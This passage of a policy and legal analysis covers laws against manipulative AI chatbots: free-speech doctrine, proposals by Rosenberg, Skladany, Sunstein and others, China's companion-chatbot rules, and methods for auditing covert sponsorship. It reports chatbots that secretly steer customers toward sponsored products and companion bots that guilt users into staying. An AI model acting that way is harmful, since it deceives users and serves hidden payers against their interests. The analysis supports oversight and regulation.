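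The families still lost at trial in 1990. Whitehead found that the supposed words were a chance combination of sounds, and that the families had not proved the sounds caused the shootings. In a similar case against the singer Ozzy Osbourne, a federal judge in Georgia found no subliminal message but agreed that such a message would deserve little or no constitutional protection.

These rulings have limited authority, since both came from trial courts and neither case involved an actual hidden message. Whitehead's first reason is still persuasive, but it doesn't apply to a chatbot's political argument, which the reader can consider and answer. It partly applies to a secretly sponsored recommendation, because the customer can evaluate the words but can't allow for a payment they don't know about.

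### Whether a chatbot's reply is speech

These tests matter only if the law restricts somebody's speech, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway considered this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by a mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot. She refused the company's request to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, writing that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Her ruling came early in the case, and she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

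Rulings about social media are mixed. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether this would still hold if the platform's owners left those judgments to an AI. That August, a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression, so it concluded that they were not covered by a law protecting websites from liability for other people's posts.

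Scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, argue that it protects most of it, because companies decide how to train their models and what the models should avoid, and because users have their own right to receive information and to use AI in creating speech. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, replies that the outputs are not protected, because a model can produce almost anything and no person intends to communicate the particular words it generates.

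Salib's argument is strongest for unexpected replies, such as an invented legal case, and weaker for persuasion that somebody has ordered. A company that instructs its chatbot to praise a sponsor's blender intends to communicate that message, even if it doesn't choose the words. A campaign that uses a model to write letters and then sends them is plainly speaking for itself. On the other side, users' right to receive information is a weak defense of hidden sponsorship, because users have little interest in being misled about who paid for the advice.

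Norton (2021), in *Manipulation and the First Amendment*, suggests instead that courts treat manipulative advertising like misleading advertising, which governments can already ban under the first step of the *Central Hudson* test. This would not affect political speech, but judges would have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary salesmanship, which researchers have found difficult.

### Applying the tests to two draft rules

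Suppose a state considers two rules. A sponsorship rule bars companies from taking payment to favor a product in a chatbot's advice unless the chatbot discloses the payment when it recommends the product. A political rule bars anyone from using AI and data about a person to tailor a political message to that person. Assume that a court treats both rules as restrictions on speech.

Courts would probably apply the commercial speech test to the sponsorship rule, because the rule covers paid promotion of particular products. A company might object that its chatbot also gives general advice, such as sleep tips before a mattress recommendation. But the Supreme Court has held that advertisers do not gain full protection just by discussing a matter of public interest.

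The state would then argue that the advice is misleading because it appears impartial even though somebody has paid for it. The bookshop experiment supports this, since most customers of the selling chatbot noticed no bias. If the court agrees, the state wins at the first step of the test.

The company would answer that everything its chatbot wrote about the product was true. If the court agrees, the state must meet the other three requirements. Preventing consumers from being misled is an accepted government interest. It is harder to show that the rule advances that interest, because labelling the sponsored books in the experiment did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose one. The state should therefore argue that disclosure helps people notice sponsored promotion, since labels and a warning roughly doubled the average detection score. It should not claim that disclosure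 will reduce sponsored purchases.

The rule also fits its purpose closely, since a company can still recommend any product as enthusiastically as it likes, provided it discloses the payment. The Supreme Court has been fairly tolerant of laws that require advertisers to add plain facts to prevent deception. A ban that covered even disclosed paid recommendations would be much more vulnerable. The state would have to argue that people who know about the payment are still too easily persuaded, which is close to the argument that failed in *Sorrell*.

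The political rule would have to pass the stricter test, because it applies only to messages about politics. It would also cover true statements, such as a letter to a dairy farmer about how a candidate voted on milk prices. The state would probably claim an interest in protecting voters from manipulation. Courts might accept a narrow version of that interest, such as preventing lies about when and where to vote, but not a wish to make campaigns less persuasive.

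Even if the court accepted the government's interest as compelling, the evidence for the rule would be weak, since personalization added so little persuasive effect in the largest experiment. The rule would also still allow a campaign to send the same false message to everybody. Requiring disclosure, or punishing specific lies about voting procedures, would restrict less speech, and a rule usually fails strict scrutiny when such alternatives exist.

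California has already failed to defend a law that was easier to justify than the political rule. The law prohibited materially deceptive AI-generated content about elections, and a man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. That law targeted deception, whereas the political rule would ban honest messages too.

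The state could try to defend the political rule as a privacy law, but it would face the same problem as Vermont if it let companies use the data for almost everything except political persuasion. It would do better to restrict the use of private chats for every purpose unrelated to the service, which would keep the chats from both campaigns and advertisers.

A rule requiring chatbots to disclose paid political messages would also have a better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, a requirement to identify who was responsible for the advertisements. That precedent is less useful against a chatbot company that secretly favors a candidate without being paid. The company could compare itself to a newspaper, which the government cannot force to be balanced.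 However, newspaper readers usually have a better idea of which side the paper is on.

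## Proposed limits on AI persuasion and what each would catch

American courts would probably accept a rule that makes chatbots disclose paid recommendations, but many critics of AI persuasion want stronger rules. Some would limit what a chatbot can learn about people, and others would limit whose interests it may serve.

### Limits on what the chatbot knows

Computer scientist Louis Rosenberg would forbid companies from "closing the loop" around people in order to persuade them. In *The Manipulation Problem*, Rosenberg (2023) compares a persuasive chatbot to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heating until the room reaches a target temperature. A chatbot could similarly try an argument, observe the user's reaction, adjust its tactics and try again, with a sponsor or a government setting the target. Under Rosenberg's proposal, companies could not, for example,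 track users' emotions through their voices or facial expressions.

Human salespeople also watch their customers and adjust their pitch, but Rosenberg argues that an AI system could detect facial movements and changes in pupil size too slight for a person to see, and record which arguments work best on each customer.

A ban on tracking emotions would be fairly easy to define but would hardly affect text chatbots. Rosenberg's broader proposal in *Worried About AI?* would stop AI systems from using people's "verbal and emotional reactions" to target them. Taken literally, this would cover any persuasive chatbot that answers an objection. For example, a chatbot would be using a verbal reaction if it suggested running to someone who said they couldn't afford a gym.

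Even this broader ban would leave much of the persuasive effect in place. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiment, a fixed message, which used no feedback from the listener, was about two-thirds as persuasive as a conversation. The bookshop's chatbot could also have attached warnings to every unsponsored book without tracking how customers reacted.

Rosenberg's latest proposal, in *AIs Are Not Jobsian Bicycles of the Mind* (2026), would ban this kind of adaptive influence unless the user had explicitly asked for help with the goal. Even then, he would allow it only for medical, health and educational purposes, with the user's consent in each case. He would also require chatbots to disclose when they are speaking for a sponsor or, "even better", outlaw conversational advertising entirely. Such a categorical ban would be much like Quebec's, since a regulator would only have to find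 the advertisement.

*Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, a 2025 proposal by Penn State Dickinson Law professor Martin Skladany, would remove neuroscience and behavioral economics from AI training data, including research on loss aversion, herd behavior and how wording affects choices. He argues that companies cannot anticipate every trick that gets a model to misbehave, but can filter its training data in advance. He would allow exceptions for medical and public health research, and for specialized educational tools kept separate from other AI systems.

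A model might work out the same weaknesses from ordinary conversation. Skladany accepts this but thinks it doesn't justify doing nothing. A more serious difficulty is that novels, sales letters and newspaper columns also teach persuasion. Sabour and colleagues found that giving a chatbot a list of psychological tactics added almost nothing to the effect of a hidden objective. Their chatbot had presumably already learned the psychology in training, so the experiment doesn't show what a model without that knowledge would do. But the political experiments suggest that such a model could still persuade people by making many factual claims.

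The filter would also make chatbots less useful to consumers. For example, a chatbot could no longer give a good answer to someone who asked why a countdown timer on a shopping site made them hurry.

### Limits on whose interests it serves

Salvi and colleagues suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial objectives, so that the system advising a customer would not also be designed to sell sponsored products. OpenAI already promises this separation for ChatGPT, so the rule would make its voluntary promise legally binding. Salvi and colleagues also suggest independent audits of chatbots' instructions and behavior, and limits on the sales techniques a shopping chatbot may use.

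The researchers have not tested separation directly, but their neutral chatbot, which was not told to sell, gave sponsors little advantage. Separation is harder to define when the shop itself gives the advice. A bookshop makes more money on some books than on others even if no publisher pays it, and someone would have to decide whether its chatbot may consider those differences in profit.

A duty of loyalty would bar a company from putting its own interests above those of the people who rely on it, much as a lawyer may not secretly work for the other side. Legal scholars including Jack Balkin, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed related duties for companies that hold personal data. Applied to chatbots, the duty would cover influence that nobody had paid for, such as an assistant favoring its owner's products or preferred political party.

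It is hard to decide what a duty of loyalty requires when a user's wishes conflict. A smoker may want a cigarette now and also want to quit, and an assistant can't serve both wishes. A strict duty to the customer would also make little sense for a car dealer's chatbot, which openly works for the dealer. The duty fits best where a company presents its chatbot as the user's own assistant.

Requiring only disclosure would interfere least with useful chatbots. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, recommends requiring disclosure of paid content but opposes banning targeted advertising, even to children. The main objection to relying on disclosure alone is that labels hardly changed what people chose in the bookshop.

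Telling people they are talking to an AI may help even less. In Diplomatic Courier, Mark Esposito, Josh Entsminger and Terence Tse (2024) point out that people became attached to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, although they knew it was a program. They add that a chatbot has nothing at stake in an argument and is very unlikely to change its position. Viewers don't expect a television commercial to change its position either, but a chatbot seems to be listening.

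In *Like it or not, AI is learning how to influence you*, Rosenberg argues that a chatbot trying to sell a car or win a vote should disclose that goal at the start. A shopper would learn more from this than from a "Sponsored" label beside one product.

### A legal right not to be manipulated

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2016) describes manipulation as influence that does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". A law that banned manipulation under this definition would cover a good deal of ordinary advertising.

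In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) supports a moral right but warns that a legal one could be too vague and too broad. He regards some manipulation as a form of theft and would begin by banning the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrollment in programs that take people's money or time.

Sunstein gave a historical reason for starting this way in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). Privacy was a new and fairly vague legal idea around 1900, and it became more specific over time. He thinks manipulation is now at a similar stage.

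Sunstein's *Manipulation As Theft* (2022) gives two moral arguments against manipulation. One is that it insults people's dignity by taking away their control over their choices. The other is that it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who know less about their lives. A chatbot with a year of someone's private conversations might hold a lot of information about their life, which would weaken the second argument. But a seller who used that information would still be using it for its own benefit.

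Secretly sponsored advice resembles a hidden term because the seller conceals something important and the customer may lose money as a result. Sunstein's approach could therefore cover it, although he doesn't use this example. A reviewer in the Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper, calls his approach "extremely limited" because manipulation is almost everywhere in advertising, lobbying and propaganda. The reviewer is right that manipulation is so common, but this is also why courts would find a broader right so hard to apply.

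### China's rules on companion chatbots

China already forbids some emotional manipulation by chatbots. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies, took effect on July 15, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Article 8 bars companies from using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. Unlike the European ban, Article 8 doesn't require the harm to be significant. Companies also may not design a service to control users' psychology, or prolong a conversation to stop someone from leaving. The rule against prolonging conversations could cover the companion chatbots that tried to make users feel guilty about saying goodbye.

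The rules apply only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question-and-answer tools and work assistants, so a shop's chatbot could secretly favor sponsored books without breaking the rules.

The fines are small, usually at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. Officials can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is probably a better deterrent.

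Before the rules took effect, three major Chinese AI platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, announced that they were suspending their AI agent features (Xinhua, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026). Doubao's feature had let users create characters to talk to, and Doubao described the change as a product adjustment. But Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law said in 冯's *拟人化互动服务之变* ("Changes in human-like interactive services", 2026) that platforms had closed the features to be safe, because they could not check every character. She also said that the rules gave no measurable standard for deciding when a chatbot was encouraging addiction.

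Feng also quotes an analyst who said officials in Shanghai had removed 14,000 AI agents. The problems Feng describes are mostly sexual content and weak age checks, so they don't show how officials would apply the ban on emotional manipulation. Another reason for caution is that Article 8 also forbids content that promotes "historical nihilism" or violates "socialist core values", so the officials who decide what counts as manipulation also police political speech.

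### Five examples

Suppose five chatbots talk with people and adapt to their replies. One coaches a smoker who has asked for help quitting. Another presents accurate evidence to someone who believes a conspiracy theory and has not asked to be talked out of it. A charity's chatbot openly asks for donations and accurately describes what the money will do. A shopping assistant secretly favors a sponsor's products but makes no false claims. The last openly supports a candidate and makes false claims about the opponent.

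The table shows what each proposal would catch by itself, assuming that Sunstein's right covers only egregious practices for now and that the disclosure rule covers both payment and purpose.

| Proposal | Smoking coach | Conspiracy chatbot | Charity fundraiser | Covert steering | False campaign claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg's ban on adaptive persuasion | Allowed with consent | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
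| Sunstein's right | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Skladany's limits on training data | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Separation and audits | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Duty of loyalty | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden only if the chatbot is the voter's own assistant |
| Disclosure alone | Allowed | Allowed if it states its purpose | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
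| China's rules | Allowed | Usually not covered | Usually not covered | Not covered in a shop | Usually not covered |

Skladany's proposal would not forbid any of these conversations, because it restricts only the data used to train the chatbots. He hopes this would make them worse at exploiting people.

The proposals also leave different gaps and would need different evidence:

| Proposal | What it misses | What an inspector would need |
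|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg's ban on adaptive persuasion | Fixed messages, however misleading | The chatbot's goal and a record of the reactions it used |
| Sunstein's right | Milder manipulation and most politics | The hidden fact, and the money or time it cost the user |
| Skladany's limits on training data | Persuasion learned from ordinary writing | The training data, or tests of what the model knows |
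| Separation and audits | Political and other non-commercial persuasion | Instructions, payment records and test conversations |
| Duty of loyalty | Chatbots that openly work for someone else | The company's goals, and which option was better for the user |
| Disclosure alone | False or one-sided claims by a chatbot with a label | Payment records, instructions and what the user saw |
| China's rules | Shopping, search and work assistants | Conversations, design documents and evidence of a harmful decision |

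Rosenberg's ban is the only proposal that clearly forbids the campaign chatbot, but it does so because the chatbot adapts to voters. A leaflet making the same false claims would remain legal, and a campaign chatbot that told the truth would be banned. A rule against false claims would fit this case much better, although an American version would face the constitutional problems that defeated California's law on deceptive election content.

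Covert steering is the easiest case for the other proposals. Separation, loyalty and disclosure would all forbid it without affecting the coach or the fundraiser. Under disclosure, the company could keep selling just as hard once it revealed the payment, while under separation it would have to remove the sales instruction.

### Whether AI persuasion needs its own ban

Opponents of a special ban argue that existing law is enough. In *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic* (2022), Patrick Grady made this case against the European Union's draft ban on subliminal AI, pointing out that the EU had already banned subliminal advertising in broadcasting and deceptive design on online platforms. Cowen raised a similar objection to Sunstein's hidden contract terms, which Cowen regards as fraud. Sunstein replied that including a term in the contract but making it hard to find is manipulative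 but not fraudulent.

Advertising law can treat leaving out an important fact, such as a secret payment, as deception. It could therefore cover the bookshop's chatbot even though, as supporters of a ban can point out, the chatbot rarely made false claims. So for paid recommendations, regulators may need better access to evidence more than a new offense. Supporters have a stronger case on politics, because consumer law would not cover an assistant whose owner secretly tilted its answers toward a political party.

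Another objection is that persuasion has no clear boundary. Grady notes that salespeople use body language that customers hardly notice, and that people differ in what they can perceive. The psychologist Eldar Shafir argues in *Manipulated as a Way of Life* (2015) that manipulation is unavoidable. He would regulate harmful manipulation, but he also wants well-meaning institutions to be more willing to manipulate people for good ends.

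Supporters could answer that a law can restrict only persuasion whose purpose is hidden. Lachman (2026) observes in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* that people know a billboard or a used-car salesman is trying to sell them something, and they can walk away. This is a good answer for covert steering, but it supports a disclosure rule as much as a ban, because the purpose is no longer hidden once the company reveals it. Supporters who also want to restrict open persuasion would need a different boundary.

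A ban could also stop persuasion that helps people. Grady's examples include a smartwatch that encourages longer exercise and a device that uses imperceptible vibrations to reduce hunger. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) argues that AI "choice engines" could help consumers who lack information or give too little weight to their future. For instance, a chatbot might steer someone away from a cheap refrigerator that would cost more in electricity. Chatbots can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories, as David Rand discusses in *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026).

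Rosenberg and Skladany both answer with exceptions for health and education. These would work well for the smoker, who wants to be persuaded. The conspiracy believer is a harder case, because few people ask for help giving up a belief they think is true. The chatbot could ask whether the person wanted to hear evidence against the belief, but those who most needed to hear it might be the most likely to refuse. A ban only on persuasion with a hidden purpose would avoid this problem, because the chatbot doesn't need to hide its purpose.

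Burtell and Woodside also warn that banning companies from using persuasive AI could shift power toward governments and criminals. The risk is real but is a weak argument for letting large companies persuade people secretly. Criminals can run their own models, but they don't have the hundreds of millions of users who already trust a popular chatbot.

Even some opponents would regulate hidden techniques. Grady would require companies to disclose subliminal methods where practical. If they did not, he would put their systems in the EU's "high-risk" category, with checks before sale and monitoring afterwards. That would be less strict than a ban, but it would give regulators information they now lack.

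### What an inspector cannot see

Suppose a customer sends a regulator a conversation in which a chatbot praised one blender and warned that another was noisy. The regulator couldn't tell from the conversation alone why the chatbot gave that advice. The second blender may really be noisy, and the chatbot might have said the same things without a sponsor. The first blender's manufacturer may have paid for an instruction to promote it. Or the chatbot's company may have trained the model on past sales until it learned to favor whichever products earned the most.

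The instruction is the easiest of these to check. A company could keep a dated copy of every version of the instructions it gives the chatbot and record which version was used for each reply. The regulator would also need payment records to learn which products were sponsored. If the chatbot took information from another company's service, the record should include that information, because it could have contained an advertisement.

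With this access, an inspector could repeat the same requests with the sponsor's instruction switched on and off. Suppose the chatbot recommends the sponsor's blender 41% of the time with the instruction and 27% without it. About 180 conversations of each kind would give the inspector an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same chance of detecting a shift from 27% to 29% would require about 7,900 of each. Software could hold that many conversations fairly cheaply, so an inspector who can control the instruction could detect even small biases.

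Sales instructions also change how a chatbot describes products. Salvi and colleagues' neutral chatbot described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same style. Even the covert version of their selling chatbot wrote 29 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and was 38 percentage points more likely to attach warnings to unsponsored books. Hiding the sales pitch made it less effective, so a company that toned down its chatbot to pass a test for these differences would lose sales.

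If the bias came from training, an inspector would learn nothing by switching off an instruction. The inspector would need an earlier version of the model for comparison, and the rule the company used to reward replies. Some systems also choose the most persuasive of several drafts, as one did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. A log of the replies sent to users would not reveal this selection, so the company would have to keep the scoring system and at least a sample of the rejected drafts.

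The user's profile matters because the same sentence can be harmless to one person and exploitative to another. A loan offer, for example, could be exploitative if the chatbot had stored the user's complaints about debt. To judge a reply, an inspector would need to know which memories, inferred traits and emotional signals the system used to produce it. Some systems may infer traits and emotions during the conversation and keep no record, so a law would have to require them to keep one.

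A law that made companies store everyone's conversations for years would create the kind of intimate archive a persuader would want. A safer law would have them keep instructions, payment records, scoring rules and old versions of models for a long time, but conversations only briefly unless a user complained. Inspectors could do most of their testing with invented customers. They would still need some real conversations, with names and other identifying details removed, because a company might recognize the test accounts and treat them differently.

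To check for banned research, Skladany suggests that companies give inspectors a random sample of their training data. If banned research made up one document in a million, an inspector who read 10,000 documents would have only about a 1% chance of finding any. He also suggests that governments and independent hackers try to get the model to reveal the forbidden knowledge, which would probably work better. However, a model could learn about loss aversion from a newspaper, so a response that explained it wouldn't prove that the company had included the banned research.

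Lawmakers could also require companies to produce the evidence. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* argues that makers of companion chatbots should have to prove their products safe before selling them. A company with a shopping assistant might have to run the on-and-off comparison itself and publish the result. Inspectors would still have to check that the company had tested the version customers used.

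None of this would work against a seller who runs an openly released model on rented computers and keeps no records. An inspector might have only the conversation. In such cases, a rule against false claims would be easier to enforce than one against hidden objectives, because the inspector can check the claims without access to the system.
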